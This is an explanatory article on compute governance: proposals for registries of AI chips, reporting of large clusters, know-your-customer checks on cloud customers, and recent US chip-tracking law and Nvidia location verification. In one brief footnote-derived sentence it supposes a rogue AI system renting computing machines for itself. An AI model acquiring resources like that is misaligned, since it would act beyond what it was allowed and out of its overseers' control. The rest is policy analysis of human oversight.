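# What compute governance researchers say about registries of AI chips and clusters

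## What could be registered, and why researchers chose compute

Compute governance is the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) through compute, meaning the computing power and hardware that developers use to train and run AI models. Since about 2023, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an Oxford-based research non-profit, and at universities, companies and think tanks have proposed that governments keep records of this hardware and its users.

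A government could record chips, clusters or customers. A chip registry would show which AI chips exist and who owns them, but not what the owner, or anyone renting from the owner, computes with them. Mandatory cluster reporting would show where large groups of networked chips are and how much computing power they hold, but not who uses that power or for what. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, an idea from banking, would identify who rents large amounts of compute, but would miss a company that runs its models on its own chips. The records therefore complement one another. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that knowing where chips are and who owns them gives a regulator limited information about their use, because most AI developers work on hardware that belongs to somebody else.

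### Chips, clusters and operations

In this literature, an AI chip is a high-end data-centre processor built for AI work. The term excludes chips for gaming and home computers, which the US export controls of 2022 and 2023 also largely exclude. Sastry and colleagues warn, however, that consumer chips may become powerful enough for uses those controls aimed to block.

A cluster is a set of AI chips networked so that they can work on one job. The chips usually sit close together, since communication over long distances makes the work less efficient. When the 2024 paper appeared, Amazon's cloud division had announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Nvidia sells these chips in units of eight, and each unit draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the 2,500 units would draw about 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking. Clusters have since grown much larger. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*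 (2025), an analysis of 500 such systems, the leading one in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, which used 200,000 AI chips and required 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households.

FLOP, short for floating-point operations, counts the arithmetic operations that a job takes in total, while FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware performs them. A cluster running at 10²⁰ FLOP/s would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and longer in practice, because chips seldom work at their full rated speed. (The 10²⁰ and 10²⁶ figures come from a 2023 US executive order.) A compute threshold, meaning the amount of computing above which a rule applies, must be in FLOP/s for a rule about clusters and in FLOP for a rule about training runs. People who work with these figures still confuse the two units. In the discussion under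 the online post *Avoid the abbreviation "FLOPs"*, a contributor whose group had measured training compute complained that readers often took the group's totals for a measure of hardware performance.

Training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data, is the most compute-intensive part of building it. Inference is running the trained model, for instance to answer a question. A single inference uses far less compute than a training run, but users request so many that inference takes up most AI compute overall. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates from around 2021 that its share was 80 to 90 per cent at Nvidia and 90 per cent at Amazon's cloud division. Yet running one copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips. A government that recorded only large clusters would therefore probably notice where a developer could train a frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability),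 but would probably miss someone running a single copy of it afterwards.

Compute providers are companies that rent out computing power, usually through the cloud. Customers pay for time on machines in the provider's data centre, which they use over a network. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate this business. The user of a rented chip is not its owner and may be in another country, and US export law has begun to take account of that. The law firm Wiley reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that an interim final rule of 16 November 2026 adds controls on certain foreign data-centre activities that involve remote access to computing power.

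### The researchers

The 2024 paper has nineteen authors. Five listed OpenAI among their affiliations, and four listed GovAI. Most of the rest came from universities and research institutes, including Cambridge, Oxford, Toronto, Georgetown, Harvard and Montreal. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, one of the pioneers of deep learning, is among them. The three corresponding authors were Girish Sastry of OpenAI, Lennart Heim of GovAI and Haydn Belfield of Cambridge.

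OpenAI took part in the paper, and its interests could lead it to favor or oppose these schemes. As a large developer, it would have to report under several of them, but it could also gain from rules that smaller rivals find costly to follow. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues raise the issue themselves in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, GovAI's summary of the paper. They call readers' suspicion "healthy" and add that many of the mechanisms had received only cursory investigation. The nineteen researchers also disagreed about which of the mechanisms, if any, would be desirable. The paper lists options with the arguments for and against them, so citing it as a joint recommendation of a chip registry overstates it.

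Heim led GovAI's compute work at the time and has written or co-written much of the literature on compute reporting and KYC. He later led the compute team at the Center on AI, Security, and Technology at RAND, a US policy research organisation. He is now an independent researcher in Washington, D.C., and GovAI's *Lennart Heim* page lists him as an adjunct fellow. He also co-founded Epoch, which produced the training compute data used in the 2024 paper, so the proposals and much of the evidence behind them come from a fairly small group of people. Janet Egan, who co-wrote the 2023 KYC proposal with Heim, was at the Harvard Kennedy School when the 2024 paper came out and had earlier been a director in the Australian Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. She is now a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and deputy director of its Technology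 and National Security Program, according to Just Security's *Janet Egan* page.

### The case for compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute matters a great deal to what AI systems can do and that governments can track it in practice.

The evidence that compute is important to AI development is mostly about growth. Over thirteen years, the compute used to train notable AI systems increased by a factor of 350 million, doubling roughly every six months. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, growing less than a hundredfold over the same period. Sastry and colleagues attribute the faster growth in training compute to ever larger clusters and the investment that paid for them. Scaling laws, which are statistical relationships between a model's inputs and its performance, gave developers a reason to spend. They indicate that a model's error on its training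 task falls smoothly as compute, data and model size increase. They predict less reliably whether a model will be able to do a particular task, because improvement on individual tasks can be sudden. Training compute is therefore a rough guide to how capable a general-purpose model is likely to be, and the model still needs to be tested.

On practicability, the paper names four properties: compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and a concentrated supply chain produces it.

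Large AI data centres are detectable because of their size. One can cover the area of several football fields and cost up to several billion dollars, and its builders need permits and a very large supply of power. Data and algorithms have no comparable physical bulk. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. The growth of clusters since then has probably made the largest ones easier to detect. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the power needs of leading systems double every year, and projects that the largest will need 9 gigawatts in 2030 if the trend holds. But an owner could conceal a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and developers may learn to spread training over many smaller sites. Most large data centres hold general-purpose machines rather than AI clusters, and satellite images may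 not be enough to tell the two apart. That seems to be part of the case for written records, since the number of chips in a building and the names of the customers have to come from the people who run it.

[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled and should read: "Images alone are therefore not enough, and that is part of the case for written records, since the number of chips in a building and the names of the customers have to come from the people who run it."]

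Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, for instance by unplugging it. They are also rivalrous, because while one user occupies a chip's capacity, nobody else can use that capacity. Once an algorithm is published, by contrast, anyone can easily copy it, and withdrawing the original doesn't remove the copies. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A register of chips can be accurate because each chip is in one place and has one holder at a time, but a register of who has a given algorithm would be out of date as soon as someone else copied it.

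Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up each chip's operations per second, its memory, and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Sastry and colleagues contrast this with talent, for which measures such as citation counts vary by field and favour older researchers. Measuring what someone has done with the hardware is harder, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that methods for calculating the compute behind a particular model are not yet fully standardised.

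Several stages of the supply chain for advanced chips depend on very few companies. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the most common type of AI chip. New entrants would need decades of development and billions of dollars, so a registry could begin with a handful of firms. Data, by contrast, can come from almost anywhere. These market shares date from 2020 to 2023, and the researchers who cite them say the shares could change. They point to China's production of a fairly advanced chip for Huawei phones, which had raised concern that export controls were speeding up China's move to its own supply chain. A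 registry would miss chips from that supply chain unless their makers joined.

Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs to AI, and the trained model that comes out, as follows.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
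| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These are judgements, not measurements. The last column also raises an objection. If only a few dozen organisations develop frontier models, a government could question them directly, or regulate the finished products as it does in most industries, without tracking chips. Sastry and colleagues expect product regulation to play a part but doubt that it would be enough against the most severe risks. Thieves can steal a model and run it on few enough chips to escape notice. Some harms would also spread well beyond the place where the model runs, as when a user shares a pathogen design that a model has produced. They conclude that regulators need to know about dangerous models while developers are still building them, and that compute is the easiest input to track. The argument assumes that some models will be dangerous enough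 to warrant oversight before release, and anyone who rejects that assumption has much less reason to want the records.

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) sorts the uses of compute policy into three categories. Visibility is the ability to know who is developing and using advanced AI, and how. Allocation is the ability to influence what gets built by changing who has compute. Governments already do this when they give academics time on public supercomputers or deny chips to a rival country. Enforcement is the ability to respond when somebody breaks a rule, and it has the least developed ideas. One is to export only chips that can connect at high speed to just a few others, which would make it hard to assemble a large cluster. Such chips did not exist when the paper was published.

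Sastry and colleagues classify an international chip registry as a visibility measure, along with estimates from public information, compulsory reporting of large-scale compute use, and methods of monitoring workloads without exposing private data. The compulsory reporting includes know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Cluster reports give a government more reliable figures than it could gather from public sources.

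The paper gives several reasons for wanting this knowledge. A court cannot penalise a firm for breaking a safety law if nobody discovers the breach, and officials can forecast AI development better if they know how much compute each developer has. Ignorance can also be dangerous between countries. During the Cold War, mistaken estimates of Soviet missile numbers, known as the missile gap, created political pressure in the United States to build more missiles. The paper suggests that secrecy about large compute investments could have a similar effect, though it acknowledges that openness could sometimes make a race worse.

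The headings overlap, as the authors acknowledge. Officials can use a register, which does not itself stop a shipment or a training run, to decide whom to supply and whom to punish. This is also why Heim and colleagues want small-scale computing left out altogether. They warn that intrusive measures could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian governments. Records are most closely linked to enforcement in cases of diversion, when chips pass to an owner or country other than the declared one. On 29 November 2026 Kevin Hassett, speaking for the Trump administration on CNN, said that the United States would tighten its controls if chips had reached China, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026).

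## A registry of individual AI chips

A chip registry would help officials catch diversion by recording who should have each chip, so inspectors could tell when one was missing. Sastry and colleagues sketch an international version in which governments would require companies that make, sell or resell AI chips to report each transfer. The reports would feed a ledger of who holds which chips and who passed them to whom, and auditors would compare it with what they found in data centres. The registry would cover new, cutting-edge chips bound for AI supercomputers. Chips sold before it opened would not appear in it unless their owners declared them separately.

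### One chip's path through the ledger

Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes a chip to Nvidia's design. The factory gives the chip an identifier and makes the first report to the registry. An assembly and test firm packages the chip, a server maker builds it into a machine, and a distributor sells the machine to a cloud company in Malaysia. Each company reports the transfer when it hands the chip on. Sastry and colleagues suggest that end users, especially cloud providers, could also track the chips they hold, which would give an unbroken chain of custody from the factory to the data centre.

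Suppose the cloud company secretly sells the machine to a buyer in China. The ledger still lists the Malaysian company as the owner, so when an auditor asks to see the chip, the company has to produce it or explain its absence. Even if the auditor never learns where the chip went, the last company recorded as holding it is responsible for the loss, so a ledger can assign liability as well as detect diversion.

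Without such visits the ledger would be weak, because anyone willing to smuggle chips is probably also willing to file a false report. In March 2026 a US indictment accused a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Server makers buy chips and resell them in servers, so the registry would rely on them to report the next owner.

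The auditor also has to know that the chip in the rack is the one in the registry, because a smuggler could copy its serial number onto a cheaper or broken chip and leave that in its place. A physically unclonable function, a circuit that works as a fingerprint, could reveal the swap. Small variations in the silicon make the circuit switch slightly faster on one chip than on another. Before shipping a chip, the maker sends the circuit a series of test signals and records its responses. An auditor can later send the same signals and compare the responses. Nobody can choose the variations, so a second chip that gives the same responses would be hard to build. Sastry and colleagues call this idea preliminary and say that how to add an identifier cheaply without harming the chip is an open question.

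End-user checks cost less, and export-control officials already use them. An inspector visits the last reported user and verifies that the chips are still there. The checks need no new hardware, only inspectors and the consent of the country where the chips are.

A manufacturer could also try to keep chips out of the ledger from the start. Sastry and colleagues call these "ghost chips", after ghost guns, the privately made firearms that carry no serial number. They think it would be very hard to build a secret factory that could make chips anywhere near the state of the art, because so few companies can make such chips. They also consider it unlikely that an existing factory would under-report its output, and suggest that inspectors could put instruments on the production line or look for undeclared purchases of chip-making materials. Their argument works well against a secret factory, but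 it does not cover one that operates openly in a country outside the registry.

### Other designs

The idea predates the 2024 paper. A 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, proposed a registry that would list each chip's owner and be updated whenever the chip changed hands. It would also track damaged and retired chips, because otherwise an owner could explain any missing chip by saying that it had broken. The author thought a government agency was the most plausible choice to run the registry, but that an international agency, an industry association or an independent watchdog could also do it.

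The article presents the technology more optimistically than Sastry and colleagues do. It points out that fewer than two dozen facilities in the world can make advanced AI chips and that manufacturers already mark the chips with unique numbers that are fairly hard to remove. On this view, tracking chips is mainly a problem of coordination and incentives, as it is for cars or company shares. The two accounts are compatible because the existing numbers are enough to track chips whose owners cooperate, while the unsolved engineering problem is how to deal with owners who would swap or forge the numbers.

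In the Asterisk scheme, the registry is the first step towards finding out what people do with the chips. Anyone with a large number of them would have to register training runs in advance, probably with the body that runs the registry. To check these declarations, the author relies on a proposal by Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral researcher at Harvard, whose 2023 work Sastry and colleagues also cite for the ledger and the end-user checks. Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store snapshots of their computations, which a regulator could compare with the declared training run. The registry matters to this plan because inspectors can only request snapshots from chips they know exist.

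A stricter variant, known as stock-and-flow accounting, would require owners to declare in real time which numbered chips they possess and would penalize any undeclared transfer. Prosecutors would have an easier case because they would only need to show that the owner failed to report a sale, not that the chip reached a forbidden country.

Convergence Analysis, a research group, examined how the United States could set up a chip registry alone. In its evaluation, published before the 2024 election, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, would administer a rule requiring companies to register high-end chips and report transfers. Registration looked easy because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 per cent of the market, so BIS could cover nearly all production by dealing with two or three companies. Most other designers rented out access to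 their chips instead of selling them. The rule has a precedent in American law, which already requires firms to report transfers of military technology.

Resales abroad would be the hardest to register. Convergence Analysis found no precedent for requiring two foreign companies to report a sale between themselves to the US government. The government could widen the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology, and threaten to cut off companies that refused to report. Convergence Analysis expected US allies to object to this as overreach and surveillance. It also considered BIS severely underfunded and thought on-chip security features would be hard to implement and could probably be bypassed. Even so, it predicted that smuggling would fall immediately. That seems optimistic, since smuggled chips change hands abroad, where the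 rule would be hardest to enforce.

### Objections and guardrails

Sastry and colleagues describe the registry and their other mechanisms as sketches rather than full policy proposals. Before building a registry, they want governments to work out whose privacy it would infringe, how corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse it, and how far it could exempt small owners. But they note that governments already track many payments and people's movements across borders. For example, an American business that receives more than $10,000 in cash in one transaction has to file a form with the tax authority.

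They cite two critics, the technology-policy analyst Adam Thierer and the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, both writing in 2023. One worry is that closer official scrutiny of computing threatens privacy and civil liberties. Another is economic. Thierer has linked the growth from digital technology to its "permissionless" character, meaning that people seldom need permission to compute something. A third is that central authority over large amounts of compute concentrates power, which companies may capture for their own ends or governments may use against dissent.

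A registry is milder than much of what these critics oppose, since it forbids nothing and does not record what a chip computes. But it would make later restrictions easier. Convergence Analysis says registration could lay the groundwork for compulsory security features on chips, or for limits on how much compute an organisation may have. How much someone trusts future governments will determine whether they see this as a benefit or as the main reason to refuse a registry.

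Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails in reply. The first is to exclude small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing. They estimate that data-centre AI chips were less than 1 per cent of the high-end chips made in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. A registry with this limit would not cover phones, laptops or game consoles. The second is to use methods that protect privacy, ideally so that a regulator learns only whether an owner has complied. The third is to reserve compute controls for harms so large that nobody could compensate for them afterwards. The fourth is for regulators to review their thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year, because a list can become too loose or too strict within months. The fifth is legal safeguards, such as limits on what regulators may ask for, protection for whistleblowers and access to the courts.

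The first guardrail is the strongest answer to the privacy objection, because hardly any individuals own chips that cost between $10,000 and $40,000 each in 2023. That answer may not last. Sastry and colleagues concede that a determined developer might link many gaming chips together despite the loss of performance, and that governments would then have to rely more on other tools. The fifth guardrail is a weaker answer to the objection about concentration of power, because courts and inspectors general can only restrain a government that obeys them, and the critics fear one that does not. An international ledger could also give the same records to governments with much weaker courts.

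### The comparison with uranium

Advocates of a registry often point to nuclear material, which governments have tracked for decades. Mines, enrichment plants and reactors keep accounts of who produces the material, where it goes and how users dispose of it. Serial numbers, seals, remote monitoring and visits by the International Atomic Energy Agency support those accounts. In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare the chip to the centrifuge that enriches uranium and the data centre to the enrichment plant, with data as the input and a trained model as the output.

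Much of the bookkeeping used in nuclear safeguards can also be applied to AI chips. Officials can number chips, seal them and inspect the buildings that hold them. The chip supply chain may even be easier to monitor, because some steps in production depend on a single company, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group oversees has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Unlike uranium, a chip emits nothing that would reveal it in a shipping container. Uranium is radioactive, so detectors at a port can pick it up, and inspectors can match its emissions to its chemical composition. Nuclear inspectors therefore have a way to catch material that someone has left out of the accounts, while chip inspectors would have to depend much more on the accounts.

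A trained model is also easier to copy than a nuclear weapon. Someone who knows how to design a nuclear weapon often still can't build one without the material, but anyone who obtains a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can copy them and run the model without the compute needed to train it. A perfect record of every chip in a cluster would therefore be little help once somebody had published or stolen the model trained there. Sastry and colleagues take this as a reason for strong cybersecurity, and for putting rules in place before dangerous weights become widely available.

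They also acknowledge that the nuclear system grew out of international crises over several decades, that it remains a patchwork, and that North Korea evaded it partly through illegal trading networks. They still find its record encouraging, because few states have acquired nuclear weapons and no terrorist has used one. That record is some evidence that governments can track a sought-after technology worldwide, although nuclear technology is easier to detect and harder to copy.

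### Location checks in the United States

American policy has since moved towards checking where chips are rather than recording who owns them. The main bill is the *Chip Security Act*, which Representative Bill Huizenga and seven colleagues from both parties introduced in the House on 15 May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' page on the bill.

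That version would make exporters adopt a "chip security mechanism" to detect diversion. The Congressional Budget Office, in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. An attestation is a signed statement, so the bill could require anything from electronic tracking to paperwork. In a blog post that quotes the bill, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, reads it as requiring only one mechanism, chosen by the Commerce Department. Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman also objects that the audits need only be "periodic", since a company that knows when inspectors are coming can move things off-site beforehand. The Malaysian cloud company in the example could also borrow chips for the day of the audit, unless the inspectors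 checked each chip's identity.

The budget office expects BIS to need ten more full-time employees under the bill, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would write regulations, process licences and look for unlicensed exporters, which leaves most of the checking to the exporters. The bill would also require companies that make, sell or transfer AI chips without needing a licence to give Commerce information on request. Officials could use that power to assemble something like an ownership ledger, but answering occasional requests is much less demanding than reporting every transfer.

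Industry has questioned whether tracking is possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could track chips. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on Foster's account.

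Congress had not enacted the bill by early December 2026, but its chances had improved. In July an item on the *Tech* page of Senator Jim Banks' office (2026) reported that Senate leaders would add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave his support on 3 December. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), this was the last approval the measure needed to join the package. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who also supports it, wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", which is much less information than the proposed registry would record.

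Before the law required it, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes the company as aiming to combat "possible smuggling and diversion". Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

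The software uses server data and signal travel times, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a computer at a known place within one millisecond can be at most 100 kilometres from it. Slow equipment can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem nearer if the reply really comes from that chip.

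Nvidia's location verification tool is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). It can distinguish Kuala Lumpur from Beijing, but not always Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait, and it cannot identify a specific building. Nvidia has not given a starting date. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about half as many as the Colossus cluster had in March 2025.

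A location check and an ownership ledger detect different changes. If the Malaysian company sells its chips to a tenant in the same building, only the ledger would show the change, because the chips have not moved. If it keeps the chips but ships them to its own office in China, the ledger stays correct, and only the location check would show that they had moved. Neither would reveal a Chinese customer renting the chips over the internet.

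A registry and reporting software also work better together. A smuggler can stop a chip from reporting by disconnecting it or removing the software. Detecting this requires a list of the chips that should be reporting and the companies responsible for them. Nvidia can compile such a list for customers who use its software, so a company may keep part of the register that researchers had imagined a government or an international body would keep.

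### Chips from a separate supply chain

Neither kind of record covers chips whose makers don't participate, and denying chips to China gives it more reason to make its own. Sastry and colleagues thought that a supply chain without American involvement would be extremely hard to build, but that over time it could reduce the ability to govern AI through compute. Tracking alone doesn't deny anyone chips, but the Chip Security Act is moving through Congress alongside the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

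Trade in chips has already shrunk. Faisal reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling its licensed H200 chips there, although it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the latest quarter. China accounts for a larger share of revenue in chipmaking machines, and ASML expects to earn about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue there. The third bill in the package, the MATCH Act, would restrict equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. If it works, advanced chips will remain hard to make outside the existing supply chain, and the argument against ghost chips will hold for longer. It would also give Chinese firms another reason to replace the foreign machines.

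## Checking who rents large amounts of compute

A chip registry would not show who rents the chips. To close this gap, Egan and Heim propose in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that compute providers run know-your-customer checks on their largest customers and report the high-risk ones to the government. When they wrote, US export controls kept Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips but not from renting them, and American cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting.

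### Metering access instead of banning it

A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have banned helping anyone in China or Macau use controlled chips remotely. Egan and Heim argue against a blanket ban. They expect that American cloud and chip companies would lose business, while China would put its effort into its own chips or rent from somebody else.

They also think rentals are easier to control than sales. Once a chip is in China, the United States can't recall it or control what it computes, and someone can combine many small purchases into a large cluster. A cloud customer only gets to use a machine for a time. The provider already meters that use for billing and can end it at any moment, so a government could allow small jobs and stop large ones. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a December 2023 comment to the Commerce Department, Heim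 and Egan add that a provider can keep checking who a customer is, whereas export controls on a chip give no oversight after the first sale.

A provider cannot take back a model that a customer has already trained and copied elsewhere. Cutting off access only helps if someone notices the customer before the training run ends, so it matters a great deal when the checks begin.

### Identity checks and reports

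The checks would apply above a compute threshold. Egan and Heim suggest initially setting it near the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, which only a handful of models had reached. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so a customer working on that scale could afford to comply. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly. They could lower it if training methods became more efficient, or raise it if defences against misuse improved.

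A customer above the threshold would give the provider its name, proof of incorporation, registered address and list of directors, and say in general terms what it wanted the compute for. It would also name its beneficial owners, which Egan and Heim define, following the US Treasury, as anyone who has substantial control of a company or owns at least 25 per cent of it. The provider would record each owner's date of birth, nationality, home address and identification number, check the answers against government registries, and keep a record of whom it had served and refused. In a footnote, Egan and Heim say the checks could also stop a rogue AI system from renting machines for itself.

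Some of the suggested criteria for a "high-risk" customer are simple, such as appearing on a sanctions list or on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply. Others are unclear funding and a request for far more compute than the leading models need. A few are very broad, such as a director's current affiliation with a research institution from a "country of concern", which might flag many harmless firms because AI research is so international.

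A new unit in the Commerce Department would design the rules with industry and enforce them, and it could order a provider to suspend a customer. The department would also change its export regulations to require a licence for supplying above-threshold compute to an organisation on the Entity List.

Because customers can rent from foreign providers, Egan and Heim also want an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 governments founded in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. The task force's members write its 40 recommendations into their own laws. The task force also publishes lists of countries with weak safeguards and calls on members to examine customers from those countries more closely.

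### When a customer would reach the threshold

Providers charge by the chip-hour and know which chips they have rented out, so they can estimate a customer's total FLOP without looking at any data. Suppose a company rents 2,000 H100 chips. Each has a rated speed of 990 teraFLOP/s, or 990 trillion operations a second, and the company's software achieves 30 per cent of that:

2,000 × (990 × 10¹²) × 0.3 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 5.1 × 10²² FLOP a day

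If the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute, the company will reach it after about 390 days. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, which the company would reach on about days 195 and 312. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

A bigger customer would leave the provider much less time. With 200,000 of these chips, a customer would pass the threshold in under four days, and the first warning would come on the second day. For customers this large, Egan and Heim rely on checks finished before the work starts rather than on warnings. The provider can check early because chips are scarce enough that large customers have to request them in advance, and an order worth tens of millions of dollars usually involves its sales staff. They expect most customers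 to use either far less compute than the threshold or far more.

The running total also overstates the compute used to train the model, because developers experiment and repeat work. Egan and Heim estimate that a project may use two to four times the compute of the training run itself. A customer whose total has reached 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP may therefore have trained a model with only 5 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

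The number of companies that would face the checks depends partly on what this much computing costs. Sastry and colleagues put the cost of 10²⁶ operations at $100 million or more, but their supporting footnote prices only 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth as many. The same inputs give about $520 million for 10²⁶. The words "or more" keep the claim true, but the figure is about five times too low. The higher cost strengthens the case for a threshold at 10²⁶, since very few customers can spend half a billion dollars on one project. As chips improve, the cost will fall, and a fixed threshold would gradually cover smaller companies.

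### Lessons from banking

From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering, and many banks ignored them. In 1985 the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000, and reporting by banks rose sharply. Customers also became more evasive, splitting sums above the $10,000 daily reporting threshold into smaller transactions. Congress later made this practice, known as structuring, a crime. Egan and Heim conclude that regulators should show early that they will impose serious penalties, and they suggest rewarding employees who report violations.

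Banks' checks on their customers are also expensive. Financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. Egan and Heim expect a compute scheme to cost far less because it would involve few customers and a small number of large, well-staffed providers. That is plausible while the threshold stays near the frontier. But they also expect training compute to keep doubling every six to twelve months, so more customers would cross the threshold each year unless the government raised it.

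The government would also need staff. The Treasury's financial-crime unit had funding for 350 people in the 2024 federal budget, and nobody had built an equivalent unit for cloud computing.

### Limits of the scheme, and the replies

Providers generally can't see what a customer is computing, because contracts protect the customer's privacy and some providers sell "confidential" computing that makes it technically impossible for them to look. A customer could therefore claim to be running a finished model while training a new one. Egan and Heim reply that the provider still knows the type of chip, the hours used and how the chips are networked, and that these tend to differ between training a model and running one. If the pattern didn't fit the stated purpose, the provider could ask questions. They admit that better verification methods need research. For now, the scheme would identify who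 was using a lot of compute fairly reliably, but it would be much less reliable for establishing what they were using it for.

Splitting purchases among providers is the cloud version of structuring. A company that needed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could buy a fifth of it from each of five providers, and none of them would see more than 20 per cent of the threshold. Egan and Heim think developers prefer one large cluster because training needs fast connections between chips. They also want providers to share information, which might require guidance on antitrust law. A technique called private set intersection would let two providers identify shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists. But in their December comment, Heim and Egan would use it only for customers close to the threshold at one provider, so it would miss the company with five equal contracts.

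Shell companies can hide a customer's real owner, as banks have found. Egan and Heim hope that a Treasury rule, due to start in January 2024, would help somewhat by making companies disclose who controls them, but they still expect determined buyers to disguise themselves. So few customers would be above the threshold that Egan and Heim suggest government investigators could do their own spot checks.

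Egan and Heim leave inference for later work, although it takes up most AI compute. They say that overseeing it could become a policy tool in future. The scheme would still cover some inference, because it counts chip-hours regardless of their use. It would therefore include a company that answers millions of users' questions with a harmless model, but not someone running a single copy of a dangerous one.

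Strict American rules could also drive customers to providers abroad. Egan and Heim propose trying diplomacy first and threatening to withhold American chips if that fails. This approach is stronger than it would be in most industries because foreign providers need those chips too, but it would weaken as China's own chips improved.

Egan and Heim also want the option of extending the checks to companies that train models on their own machines. Otherwise the checks would miss some of the largest developers and burden companies that rent compute but not those that own it.

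### From an executive order to an export rule

In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, to stop hackers from using rented machines. The work stalled after industry objected. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 also required Commerce to propose rules under which cloud companies would report any foreign customer who used their services to train a large AI model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. At first, this covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

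Heim and Egan supported that figure in their comment, although it is about five times the estimate for GPT-4. No existing model had reached it, but they expected the next generation to. They asked Commerce to cover models that were dangerous for reasons other than hacking, and to collect figures every six months on the amount of compute that providers had contracted to each region. A jump in small orders from China might mean that developers were splitting up a large job. Until the next models proved dangerous, they wanted to restrict only organisations on the Entity List, not whole countries. Providers could quickly cut off access later.

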